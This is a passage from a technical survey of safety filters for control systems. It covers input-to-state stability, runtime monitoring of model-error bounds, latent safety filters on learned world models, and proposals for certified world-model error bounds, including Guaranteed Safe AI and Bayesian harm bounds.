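The tube theorem guarantees no violations if |w| ≤ 1 and nothing at all if |w| reaches 1.01. *Input-to-state stability* (ISS) is a form of guarantee without such a threshold. A system has this property if, for every starting state and every sequence of disturbances,

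|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + γ(largest |w| so far).

The term β is the effect of the starting state, which dies out over time. The function γ starts at zero and increases with the size of the disturbance. In the running example, if the plan holds z at 0 and the actuator never saturates, the state follows x⁺ = 0.5x + w, so

|x(k)| ≤ 0.5ᵏ|x(0)| + 2 × (largest |w| so far).

Disturbances of size 1 can eventually keep the state at a distance of 2 from the origin, and disturbances of size 1.1 can keep it at a distance of 2.2. If the disturbances stop, the state converges to the origin, which *Deadbeat Robust Model Predictive Control* (2023) notes is true of input-to-state stability (ISS) in general.

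Input-to-state stability (ISS) limits how far the state can go but does not guarantee that it stays within its constraints. If the plan holds z at 8, a steady disturbance of 1.1 takes the state to 10.2. *Input-to-state safety* applies the same idea to a safe set. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) uses input-to-state safety for systems whose actions take effect after a delay. If prediction errors are larger than the filter can tolerate, the state may leave the safe set but stays within an enlarged version of it.

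Actuator limits can end this gradual decline abruptly. With the plan at 8, the feedback reaches its limit of −4 at x = 11.43, where a steady disturbance of about 1.71 takes the state. The violation grows gradually as the disturbance rises from 1 to 1.71. Any larger steady disturbance pushes the state past x = 11.43, and it diverges because even full correction can no longer hold it.

Model error is a further difficulty because it depends on the state, so its largest value is not known in advance. If the error is cx, an outside disturbance d also acts, and the plan is at 0, the state follows x⁺ = (0.5 + c)x + d. When c is 0.15, the system is still ISS with respect to d, but the factor of 2 rises to 2.86. When c is 0.5 or more, deviations no longer shrink and the system is not ISS. The designer therefore still needs a bound on how fast the error grows with the state, but it can be looser than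 the 0.1 that the tube at z = 8 required.

### Relaxing the initial state

If disturbances can be arbitrarily large and actions are limited, a controller can in general ensure input-to-state stability (ISS) only for a system that is stable without feedback. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022) starts with such systems and assumes a strong form of *open-loop stability*. If two copies of the system start in different states and receive the same actions, their states must converge. For example, the levels of two identical water tanks with open drains and the same inflow converge because the fuller tank drains faster.

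The planner keeps all its constraints hard, including the terminal set, but it can start the plan at any state z₀ instead of the measured state x. The objective penalizes the distance between x and z₀. The resting point is always a valid z₀, so the problem has a solution however far a disturbance has pushed the system. In effect, the planner finds a nearby state from which a valid plan exists and applies the action that suits that state.

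The real system and the plan receive the same action, so open-loop stability brings them closer together. At the next step, the planner can use the shifted plan, which has a lower cost. The distance penalty also falls, apart from an increase bounded by the size of the latest disturbance. Köhler and Zeilinger conclude that the controlled system is input-to-state stable (ISS) for disturbances of any size.

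They also show that the sum of squared constraint violations over a run is at most the sum of three terms. The first is a constant times the squared distance from the starting state to the set where valid plans exist. The second shrinks as the penalty weight rises. The third is a constant times the sum of squared disturbances. They call this bound largely qualitative because the constants are hard to determine. A variant adds a tube for disturbances up to a chosen size, so only the excess over that size counts in the third term.

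Köhler and Zeilinger simulated four connected water tanks with two controlled inflows. The target level in two of the tanks was 1.3, close to the upper limit of 1.36. The simulation had no disturbances for the first 50 steps. The maximum disturbance size then rose steadily to 0.05 at step 350 and fell back to zero at step 650.

Ordinary MPC became infeasible soon after the disturbances began. MPC with soft state constraints lasted longer but also became infeasible, because each plan still had to end in a hard terminal set. The relaxed scheme had a solution at every step, but it broke the level limits while the disturbances were large. In the first 50 steps, the three controllers' tracking errors were within 0.3 per cent of each other, so the relaxation barely affected tracking in normal operation. Köhler and Zeilinger stopped each controller when it became infeasible, so the test does not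 show how ordinary MPC would have done with a good fallback.

**Comparison with soft constraints.** In another simulation, a mass on a spring starts at increasing distances from its target, which has the same effect as a single large disturbance. The table gives each controller's cost relative to that of the relaxed scheme.

| Controller | At the edge of the ordinary MPC's range | 1.52 times as far | 4 times as far |
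|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed initial state | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Soft constraints, ordinary terminal set | 100% | infeasible | infeasible |
| Soft constraints, enlarged terminal set | 100% | 102.4% | infeasible |
| Soft constraints, no terminal set | 116.2% | 109.0% | 96.7% |

Removing the terminal set kept the soft-constrained problem solvable but required a much larger terminal penalty, which worsened the controller's performance near the target. At the middle distance, the two soft-constrained controllers that still worked had 5 to 8 per cent less constraint violation than the relaxed scheme, because they penalise violations directly.

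**The price.** The relaxed scheme gives up guaranteed constraint satisfaction. Köhler and Zeilinger themselves recommend robust MPC for safety-critical applications where violations are intolerable.

For unstable systems such as the running example, they add feedback that pulls the real state towards the plan, and they allow the action to exceed its limits temporarily. Suppose the state is at 13 and the plan starts at 8 and stays there. The planned action is −1.6 and the feedback adds −0.7 × 5 = −3.5, for a total of −5.1. An actuator that can deliver only −4 does not meet the theorem's conditions.

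The proof also requires an objective that penalises distance from a resting point, and a safety filter's objective does not. Wabersich and Zeilinger raise this objection to earlier ISS methods and add that a controller that steers the system towards a resting point may break its constraints for longer than one that steers it towards the safe set. Köhler and Zeilinger list errors in model parameters as an open issue, and these errors are a main concern for learned models.

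| Response | Main conditions | Guarantee after an exceedance |
|---|---|---|
| Old plan with feedback | A stored plan and enough actuator reserve | None in general |
| Plain soft constraints | A soft terminal set | The problem has a solution at every step |
| Predictive control barrier function (Wabersich and Zeilinger) | Exact model; state in the recovery domain; no further disturbances | Return to the safe set |
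| Robust version (Didier and Zeilinger) | State in the recovery domain; later disturbances inside W | Return to the safe set |
| Relaxed initial state (Köhler and Zeilinger) | Open-loop stability or soft input limits; a suitable objective | ISS and a bound on total violation |

### Checking the bound during operation

A filter can test its main assumption at every step by checking whether the measured next state minus the predicted one lies in W. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses this kind of check to determine whether a robot's observed motion is consistent with the verified model. The monitors that run the check come from ModelPlex, a method that derives them from the model along with a proof of their correctness.

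In the 1.35 case, such a monitor would raise an alarm at step 1, when the error is 1.2 and the state is 9.2. If the filter switched to full correction at once, the state would fall to 8.42 and never cross its limit. Waiting until step 2 would still be safe, because the state would fall from 9.98 to 9.47.

A larger disturbance may leave no time to react. If a gust takes the state from 8 to 12 in a single step, the alarm sounds only after the state has passed 11.43. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes that a filter can discard a bad command before it reaches the actuators, whereas a monitor detects a departure from the model only through its physical effects. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) gives an example where the monitor detects a broken assumption about the environment only after the controller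 has taken an unsafe action. Designers can get an earlier warning by setting the alarm threshold below the assumed bound. With a threshold of 0.8, the alarm in the 1.35 case would sound at any state above 5.33.

What a single exceedance proves depends on what the designer claimed about the error bound W. If the claim was that the error never leaves W, one exact measurement outside W disproves it and voids the guarantee, even if the exceedance did no harm. If the claim was that W contains the error everywhere with 95 per cent probability, an exceedance shows that this machine is one of the cases where the bound is wrong. If the claim was that the error has a 95 per cent chance of staying inside W at each step, about five exceedances per hundred steps are normal.

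Sensor error makes the test inconclusive near the bound. If each measurement in the running example may be off by 0.1, the calculated model error may be off by 0.1 + 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.22. A calculated error then proves an exceedance at that step only if it is above 1.22, and rules one out only if it is below 0.78.

An exceedance can also help the engineer repair the bound if the form of the error is known. If the error is proportional to the state, an error of 1.2 at x = 8 means a coefficient of 1.35 and an error of at most 1.5 within the limits. A one-step filter with a margin of 1.5 would then be safe again. If the form is unknown, the measurement shows only that a bound of 1 is too small, and recalibrating the margin from data brings back the feedback problem described earlier.

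A long run without exceedances is weak evidence that they cannot happen. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. A filter that runs ten times a second for 100 hours makes 3.6 million checks. If none shows an exceedance, the upper limit under this rule is still one in every 1.2 million steps, or about one every 33 hours.

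Even that figure holds only if the steps are independent and future conditions match those of the test. With a coefficient of 1.35, a controller that keeps |x| below 6.67 could run for years without the disturbance exceeding its bound. The first violation would come when something pushed the state closer to its limit, where the guarantee matters most.

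## What safety filters built on learned world models guarantee

The filters described so far receive the state as a short list of numbers with known meanings. A robot that uses cameras to handle a soft bag has no such list. A *latent safety filter* works on the internal state of a *world model*, a learned model that predicts how an environment changes in response to actions. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, proposed the design that later filters extend. They used it to stop a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag, a failure easy to recognise in an image but very hard to write as an equation.

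### From camera image to intervention

The filter has four learned parts.

1. An *encoder* turns each camera image into a latent state z, a vector of numbers.
2. A *transition model* predicts the next latent state z′ from z and the action a.
3. A *failure classifier* ℓ(z), trained on labelled images, is positive for safe states and negative for failures.
4. A *value function* V(z) estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as it can from now on.

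A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains V "in imagination", on sequences that the transition model generates while the robot stands still. It looks for a function that satisfies

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)},

where γ is slightly below 1. If the model's predictions are random, V(z′) is an average over them. The minimum keeps the worst moment of a sequence in the value, so a negative V means that the robot will fail whatever it does. The same training produces a safety policy, which chooses the action with the highest value. During operation, the filter predicts z′ for the proposed action. If V(z′) is above a small threshold, the action goes through, and otherwise the safety policy takes over.

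Nakamura and colleagues tested the design on a simulated car for which they could compute the exact solution. From 250 states where an exact controller could avoid the obstacle, the image-based policy avoided it in 240, and a policy trained on the car's true position and heading avoided it in 246. They write that even a perfectly solved value function would give assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. In the running example with |u| ≤ 2.5, such a function would wrongly rate x = 9 as safe, as would a terminal set that is invariant only for the model.

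### Which premises have a counterpart

| Premise of a predictive filter | Counterpart in Nakamura and colleagues' design |
|---|---|
| Model error stays within a stated bound | None |
| The disturbance set is right | None; V averages over the model's own random predictions |
| The terminal set is invariant for the real system | The safety policy keeps the real robot in the region where V is positive; training only approximates this |
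| The real dynamics are regular | Boundedness, which gives the equation for V a unique solution but does not limit model error |
| The filter has the true state | The latent state contains everything that matters for safety |
| The solver finishes in time | Training has found the right V; evaluating it takes one pass through the networks |

The classifier adds a further premise, because it must recognise every failure.

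*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing error bound and comes closest to tube MPC. They calibrate sets of latent prediction errors on held-out transitions, plan with a tube built from those sets, and tighten the limits that a learned classifier defines. By their theorem, the latent state stays inside the tube for all T steps of the plan with probability at least 1 − δ. They allow a miss probability of δ/T at each step, so a 20-step plan with δ = 0.05 needs at least 399 calibration transitions.

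The theorem assumes that the errors under the new controller are exchangeable with the calibration errors, but feedback can break this assumption. It also treats deviations from the plan as linear, without the allowance for curvature that Leeman and colleagues include. The planning problem has no terminal set, so nothing guarantees that a valid plan will exist later. In a simulated task where a gripper had to stay below 9 centimetres, the method was safe in 94 per cent of runs, compared with 25 to 31 per cent for the same planner without tubes.

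### The encoder must keep what matters for safety

Different physical states can share one latent state, either because the image does not show the difference or because the encoder drops it when compressing the image. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of the first case, a cooking robot whose camera images do not reveal temperature.

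*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows that a filter can fail without any model error when its encoder drops information that safety depends on. The paper's example is a cart that balances a pole on a four-metre track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and rotation speed but drops the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole's motion does not depend on the dropped variables, so a latent model can predict it exactly. In two runs with identical latent histories, the cart left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 seconds in one run and 1.8 seconds in the other. No monitor that receives only latent states and actions can distinguish these runs.

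Whether a filter can allow for the missing information depends on how that information changes over time. Suppose the running example has a second variable y that the encoder drops, and safety requires |x| + |y| ≤ 10. If |y| never exceeds 2, the filter can subtract 2 for y and 1 for model error from the limit of 10, and require |1.2x + u| ≤ 7. If y grows by 10 per cent at every step and has no effect on x, no limit on x can keep the system safe.

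Mootz and colleagues prove a general version. Let h be the true safety value, negative when the system is unsafe. If a barrier function on the latent state meets its conditions under the latent model, then

h ≥ −(Lε/r + D)

at all times. Here ε bounds the latent model's error, L limits the barrier's slope, and r is the rate at which the barrier may fall. The first term comes from Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*. D is the *fiber defect*, the most by which true safety can fall below a reference value among reachable states that share a latent state. The barrier must not overstate safety at the reference states. Because the bound is negative, the designer has to build both margins into the barrier and verify it again before the result guarantees safety.

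A small model error is not evidence that D is small. Mootz and colleagues trained 60 small encoders for the cart and pole, and required that the cart's position be recoverable from the latent state in half of them. The requirement cut the median estimate of D from 0.80 to 0.03, although the average model error was somewhat higher. With the estimated margins, the bound could classify some region as safe for 29 of the 30 encoders with the requirement, and for none of the 29 usable encoders without it. The estimates are diagnostic, not certified bounds, and they used the cart's true state, which a camera-based system lacks.

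*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses recorded transitions labeled safe or hazardous to measure how much an encoder merges the two kinds. It groups similar latent states and actions into cells and defines the *overlap* as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. A filter that treats everything in a cell alike and lets no recorded hazard through must reject all the safe transitions in these mixed cells, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions it can reject.

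Their test used a simulated ball in a maze, with a block that appeared only in the camera image. The overlap was 96 to 97 per cent for a standard world model's encoder, 94 to 96 per cent when the world model was also trained on safety labels, and 44 to 46 per cent for a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. A filter using the standard encoder distinguished none of the pairs, while one using the separate encoder handled 86 per cent correctly.

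Both filters nevertheless satisfied the same guarantee. Conformal calibration limited the probability of accepting a hazardous action to 2 per cent, and the measured rates were 1.8 per cent for the standard encoder and 2.1 per cent for the separate one. For hazards that the block caused, the rates were 15.3 and 2.9 per cent respectively. The limit applies to the average over all hazards, so it can hold even for a filter that cannot detect one kind of hazard. An auditor should therefore ask for the rate for each important kind of hazard.

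This guarantee concerns physical outcomes, unlike a bound on latent error, because the labels record whether the ball hit something. If braking always works from recoverable states, the guarantee also limits the chance of leaving those states in one step. Like other per-step limits, it does not cover a whole run. The calibration hazards came from random actions, and extending the bound to actions proposed by a planner is future work.

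### Ensemble disagreement

Cao and Bansal's filter, UNISafe, and ACoFi each estimate how much to trust the world model. All three use only latent states and actions, so none can detect information that the encoder has dropped completely.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes UNISafe, which trains several networks to predict the next latent state. If their disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the transition as a failure, and the value function learns to avoid it. Seo and colleagues calibrate the threshold on whole trajectories. With probability at least 1 − α₂, a new trajectory from the same distribution will have disagreement below the threshold on at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of its transitions.

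This guarantee limits false alarms, so it would also hold with an infinite threshold, at which the filter would never raise an alarm. Seo and colleagues call it a component-level assurance and acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even where the networks agree. In a simulated task of pulling a block from a stack, failures fell from 30 per cent with the original latent filter to 20 per cent with UNISafe.

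In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement reveals errors that build up over an imagined sequence. They used the recurrent architecture of Dreamer, a widely used family of world models, on four simulated control tasks. They decoded latent states into body positions and compared these with the simulator's over 50 steps. From familiar starting states, the position error grew while disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar ones, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, although the error remained large.

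Berger and colleagues attribute this to imagined sequences drifting towards regions well covered by the training data, where the networks' predictions agree. Their evidence for the drift is visual, and they describe it as an observation rather than a definitive finding. The experiments cover one architecture. Still, low disagreement late in an imagined sequence is poor evidence that the sequence is accurate, and a latent filter's value function learns from such sequences.

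### Value consistency

ACoFi, the filter by Huriot and colleagues that switches to a backup policy after prediction errors, checks the value function against itself. Before an action, a network predicts the action's safety value Q. After the next image arrives, the filter computes the value again as

R = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), V(z′)},

where z′ now comes from the new image. The error is Q − R if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Adaptive conformal inference sets the margin from past errors.

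The theorem guarantees that, in the long run, the learned value V falls below its predicted lower bound on at most a share α of all steps. Huriot and colleagues also write that at least a share 1 − α of the steps under the task policy meet the safety threshold, but this does not follow, because the misses could all fall on those steps. In their driving test with α = 0.1, the backup policy controlled 46 per cent of steps, so the theorem would allow misses on about 19 per cent of the steps under the task policy. Both claims concern V, which can be wrong about the real system.

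### The gap between prediction and observation

The filter in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) directly compares the world model's prediction with the next image.

1. It encodes the new image as z and measures the distance e between z and the latent state predicted one step earlier.
2. It uses adaptive conformal inference to choose a radius from the past distances, capped at a value q_max.
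3. It predicts the next latent state under the proposed action and searches within the radius for the state with the lowest V.
4. It passes the action if even that lowest value is above the threshold, and otherwise applies the safety policy.

To choose the cap, the method takes a high quantile of the errors in each calibration trajectory and then a high quantile of those values. Early in a run, when there are few observed errors, the filter uses the full cap.

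They compared the three error signals on a simulated car. Its world model learned from 1,500 trajectories on normal ground, and the test added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. In the run they show, disagreement stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Across positions and headings, disagreement did not differ noticeably between slippery and normal ground, because the networks had all learned the same speed and so agreed on a wrong prediction. ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the region, and that car also crashed. The distance e rose sharply on entry, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

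### What Cao and Bansal's theorem covers

The theorem limits the share of steps on which e exceeds the radius. For a new trajectory of T steps that is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, this share is at most

α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(Tλ)

with probability at least 1 − α_cal. The first term is the target for the adaptive radius, the second allows for steps on which the cap is too small, and the third shrinks as the run gets longer.

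In a simulated robot-arm test with α = 0.2, α_traj = 0.1, α_cal = 0.05 and λ = 0.05, the error exceeds the radius on at most a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of T steps, with probability 95 per cent. For 100 steps, this limit is 47 per cent. For 24 steps or fewer, it is above 100 per cent, so there is no guarantee. With the settings for a real arm, the limit is 0.45 + 17/T and holds with probability only 75 per cent.

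The theorem does not cover collisions, which can happen even if the error never exceeds the radius. Suppose the latent state in the running example is x itself, |u| ≤ 2.5, and the radius is always 1. A perfect value function for the model is V = 10 − |x|. At x = 8, the controller proposes u = −0.7. The model predicts 8.9, and the worst state within the radius is 9.9, where V is still positive, so the filter allows the action. The real state moves to 9.7, and even the strongest correction, u = −2.5, then takes it to 10.11, where V is negative. Both errors were below 1. The filter failed because V is based on the model's dynamics, and the real system cannot recover from some states where V is positive. In practice, the search for the lowest V within the radius may also miss it.

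The simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With the world model's ordinary errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the other methods. When they changed the model's time step or delayed the images, their filter had the highest success rate, while UNISafe had fewer failures but often stalled.

Recorded successes and failures were replayed in 480 runs on a real arm that threw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. When the images were ten steps late, the paper's filter rescued twice as many of the failures as the best competing method. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the other methods but within the 67 milliseconds available.

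The theorem does not apply to the tests where the filter had its clearest advantage unless the calibration trajectories contained the same delays and speed changes. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's own recovery actions can also break exchangeability if the calibration set contains no such actions, and they claim no formal safety guarantee.

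## Whether a general-purpose world model could supply certified error bounds

Each latent filter in the previous section used a world model trained for one task or environment. A general-purpose model would predict the effects of many kinds of action in many kinds of environment. If someone could certify a bound on its error once, every filter built on it could use that bound. *Reduced-Order Models* (Ghosh, 2026), a position paper, finds no accepted way to certify a bound on a neural dynamics model's prediction error before a controller uses the prediction.

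### Two proposals that need a bound

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed an agent that plans with a learned world model. The agent predicts the outcome of each candidate sequence of actions, scores the outcomes with a set of cost functions and carries out the sequence with the lowest cost. The designer fixes some of the cost functions permanently, and LeCun has since called the protective ones guardrail objectives. A guardrail applies to the predicted outcome, so a wrong prediction can let through an action whose real outcome breaks the limit, as with the filter that ignored model error in the running example.

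LeCun also favours models that predict an abstract representation of the next observation and leave out details that are hard to predict. The representation must then keep everything the guardrails measure. Ghosh discusses a 2026 theorem by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero about one such design, LeJEPA. Under the theorem, LeJEPA's encoder recovers the world's true variables, up to a linear transformation, if those variables are normally distributed and change by fixed rules with additive noise. The theorem concerns what the encoder represents and does not bound the error of a particular prediction.

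The second proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), makes the need for a bound explicit. It describes systems with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier proves, relative to the world model, that the AI meets the specification, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of what could happen. A predictive safety filter is a small system of this kind. Its constraints are the specification, its dynamics model and disturbance set are the world model, and it verifies actions by solving a planning problem.

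Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Today's large video and latent models are trained black-box simulators, which are at level 1, just above having no world model. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model, and level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical laws.

Proponents of a general-purpose world model also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They argue that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that any AI able to reliably carry out elaborate, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. They add that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. The argument from dangerous AI does not show that a model could support certified bounds. A planner can succeed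 if its model is accurate along the path it takes, whereas a certified bound must also hold for the actions it rejects and in the rare states where failures occur. Explicit assumptions are easier for an auditor to find, but they still need evidence.

They suggest a way to include model uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe in the model should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an agent that acts ten times a second for an hour, 99 per cent safety would require ε to be below about 1 in 3.6 million. The formula also requires the limit ε to hold at each step regardless of what happened at earlier steps. If ε is only an average over all runs, the guaranteed probability falls to 1 − nε. Over 1,000 steps with ε = 0.001, the guarantee falls from 37 per cent to zero.

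Current planners can work well without any value for the world model's error. In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) describe a robot that uses a video world model to predict the results of possible actions and a vision-language model to choose among them. It outperformed leading robot policies on new tasks and layouts. Their analysis of a single planning step includes a term for the world model's error, but this term is "defined rather than assumed small", so they call the result an error decomposition and not a performance guarantee.

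### Six tests for a claimed bound

No single measure of error suits all world models, because they predict different things. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five overlapping families, whose models may predict latent states, rewards, images, the positions of objects, or future actions together with their results. If a distant pedestrian covers 20 pixels of a 256 × 256 image, a model that erases the pedestrian but gets everything else right has an average pixel error of at most 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors in a latent state are even harder to interpret, because a designer can halve them by halving every latent coordinate and adjusting the decoder to match.

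An error bound holds only over a specified range of inputs. In the running example, the error 0.1x has a bound of 1 only because |x| ≤ 10, whereas a general-purpose model accepts almost any image. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for agents pursuing goals that consist of many subgoals. If an agent's choices depend only on its goal and present state, and it is less than optimal, then for any fraction of the best possible success rate, however small, the agent falls below that fraction on some sufficiently long goal. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that is 1 per cent less likely than the best one to complete each subgoal is only about half as likely to complete 69 in a row.

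By the covering count in the section on Lipschitz constants, covering the space of 64 × 64 colour images at ten samples per axis takes 10^12,288 samples. Real images occupy a tiny part of that space, but a designer who relies on this has to describe that part and show that the camera never produces an image outside it.

Most large models contain *self-attention* layers, which replace each element of the input with a weighted average of all the elements. Each weight grows exponentially with the product of two elements. Suppose the input is three numbers, 0, a and −a, and every matrix in the layer is 1. The slope of the first output with respect to the first input is then (2a² + 1)/3, which is 67 at a = 10 and about 6,667 at a = 100. If a has no limit, neither does the slope, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

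A network's Lipschitz constant limits how much the network can magnify the distance between two inputs. Keeping the inputs within a fixed range makes this constant finite, and normalisation layers do this inside most large networks. The resulting bound can still be too large to be useful. If each of 48 layers can at most double a distance, multiplying the layers' constants gives 2⁴⁸, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. The true constant may be far smaller, but someone has to prove that before a certified error bound can rely on it. The designer would also need a Lipschitz constant for the real system, which impacts can make infinite.

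Ghosh notes that the most informative conditions for modelling an industrial plant are faults and excursions beyond normal limits, which a prudent operator avoids. More data from normal operation may never fill this gap. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Dual-Frontier* with an agent that considers two actions. Its model predicts that both will fail, and the agent always breaks the tie by choosing the first, which does fail. Even after unlimited runs, the recorded data would be the same whether the second action always works or never works, and the model is exactly right about everything the agent has done. The agent could only find out by trying the second action, and for a safety filter the untried action may be the dangerous one.

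A system's safety record can stop predicting its risk when people react to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that completes a million miles without needing its test driver. Other motorists may then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. The paper suggests modelling people as a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities, and verifying safety for every behaviour in the set. This removes the need to predict what people will do, but it can leave few safe actions. If a pedestrian may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, a car that will pass in two seconds needs 4 metres of clearance, so it may have to stop on a narrow street.

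### Giving up generality

The simplest response to these tests is to restrict the domain. Dalrymple and colleagues propose several near-term projects, including DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI hardware that provably works only in permitted places. For self-driving cars, they would verify the controller in specified scenarios and monitor during operation whether the scenarios' assumptions hold. If the assumptions failed, a backup system designed for weaker assumptions would take over. They also suggest authorising an AI for a limited time and verifying it again before renewal, which shortens the period that the verifier must cover.

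A general-purpose model could still make the predictions within such a domain. Suppose such a model predicts the next state in the running example from a camera image and treats the action correctly. If the engineer proves the same limits on the model's slope as for the neural network in the section on Lipschitz constants, the error again changes by at most 0.15 per unit of x, because the range of the real coefficient is known. If the error is zero at x = 0, it is at most 1.5 for |x| ≤ 10, which is small enough for the one-step filter. Most of this bound comes from knowledge of the machine, so a different machine would need a new bound even with the same world model.

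### Reduced-order models

Ghosh argues that engineers built world models with error estimates long before the term "world model" became popular. A *reduced-order model* replaces a detailed physical simulation, which may take hours to run, with a few variables that capture most of the behaviour.

The paper's main example is a system from the early 2010s that controlled the cooling of a data centre.

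1. Engineers recorded the air temperature at about 100 points under various conditions.
2. They calculated a small set of patterns, called modes, whose weighted sums reproduce the recordings closely. Ten or fewer weights then described the temperature of the whole room.
3. They modelled how the weights change with the air conditioners' settings and the computers' heat output.
4. Before using a prediction, the system estimated its error from how the new conditions compared with the recorded ones.

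The estimated error was a few per cent within the range of the recordings and about 10 per cent outside it, where errors at individual points could be larger. The system did not rely on predictions beyond some tens of seconds. On the real facility, it cut cooling energy by tens of per cent compared with cautious fixed settings.

Ghosh calls the error estimate an analytical bound, but the model includes constants that the engineers fitted to experiments in that facility, and the figures hold "at high confidence", not with certainty. Under the earlier audit procedure, the bound is therefore partly estimated. The share of variation that the modes capture does not bound the error either. If they capture 99 per cent of the squared variation in the recordings, the typical error is still 10 per cent (√0.01) of the typical variation.

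The method also has limits that learned models might overcome. A small set of fixed patterns describes moving fronts and strongly nonlinear flows poorly, and each new building needs its own experiments. Ghosh therefore suggests pairing a large learned model, which proposes actions, with a verifiable reduced-order model, which accepts or rejects them. This safety filter's guarantee comes entirely from the reduced-order model, so it would not need an error bound for the learned model.

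### Certifying only some transitions

Another approach is to recover a world model from an agent's behavior. According to Lu and colleagues, Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent that performs nearly optimally on a wide range of long goals must contain an accurate world model, and that the model can be recovered from the agent's choices. Because no realistic agent performs that well on all such goals, Lu and colleagues certify individual transitions.

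Suppose action a leads from state s to state s′ with probability P. The tester offers the agent a choice between two goals over n attempts: making the transition exactly r times, or exactly r + 1 times. The agent's first action reveals which goal it is pursuing. If P is below (r + 1)/(n + 1), the lower count is more likely, so a perfect agent chooses it. The tester repeats this choice for each r, finds the smallest r for which the agent chooses the lower count, and estimates P as (r + 0.5)/(n + 1).

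With n = 9 and P = 0.73, a perfect agent chooses the higher count up to r = 6 and the lower one from r = 7. The estimate is 0.75. For an agent whose success rate on these goals is within a fraction δ of the best possible, the theorem limits the error to

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

In this example, the limit is 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.087 for δ = 0.1. Longer tests shrink only the first term, so with δ = 0.1 the limit stays above about 0.025 however large n is.

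The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed state space and a deterministic policy. A more basic problem is that the printed algorithm takes P itself as an input and issues a certificate only if P lies within the range that the agent's choices imply. A tester must therefore already know P to check whether the agent's implicit model agrees with it. The method can compare an agent with a trusted reference, such as a simulator, but it does not provide such a reference for the real world.

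### Limiting the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses many complete candidate models, called *theories*, rather than requiring one accurate model. Each theory assigns every action a probability of harm. The theories have prior weights, and Bayesian inference raises the weights of those that predict the data well. A correct theory with little weight could have little effect on an average, so the filter uses the most pessimistic of the plausible theories.

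The method ranks theories by weight and counts a theory as plausible if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is plausible at every time, so the real probability of harm is never above the highest value that any plausible theory gives. This guarantee does not require the data to be independent.

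In the running example, take two theories with coefficients 1.2 and 1.3 and equal prior weights. For δ = 0.01, α must be below 0.005. Suppose misleading data have shifted the weights to 0.99 and 0.01. At x = 8, the action u = 0.4 is safe under the first theory but breaks the limit under the second. The average probability of harm is 1 per cent, so a filter that uses this average and tolerates 5 per cent would allow the action. The cautious filter rejects it because a weight of 0.01 is enough for the second theory to count as plausible.

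The main premise is that the list of theories includes the true one. At x = 8, the action u = −0.5 counts as safe under both theories, which predict 9.1 and 9.9, but if the real coefficient is 1.35, the system goes to 10.3.

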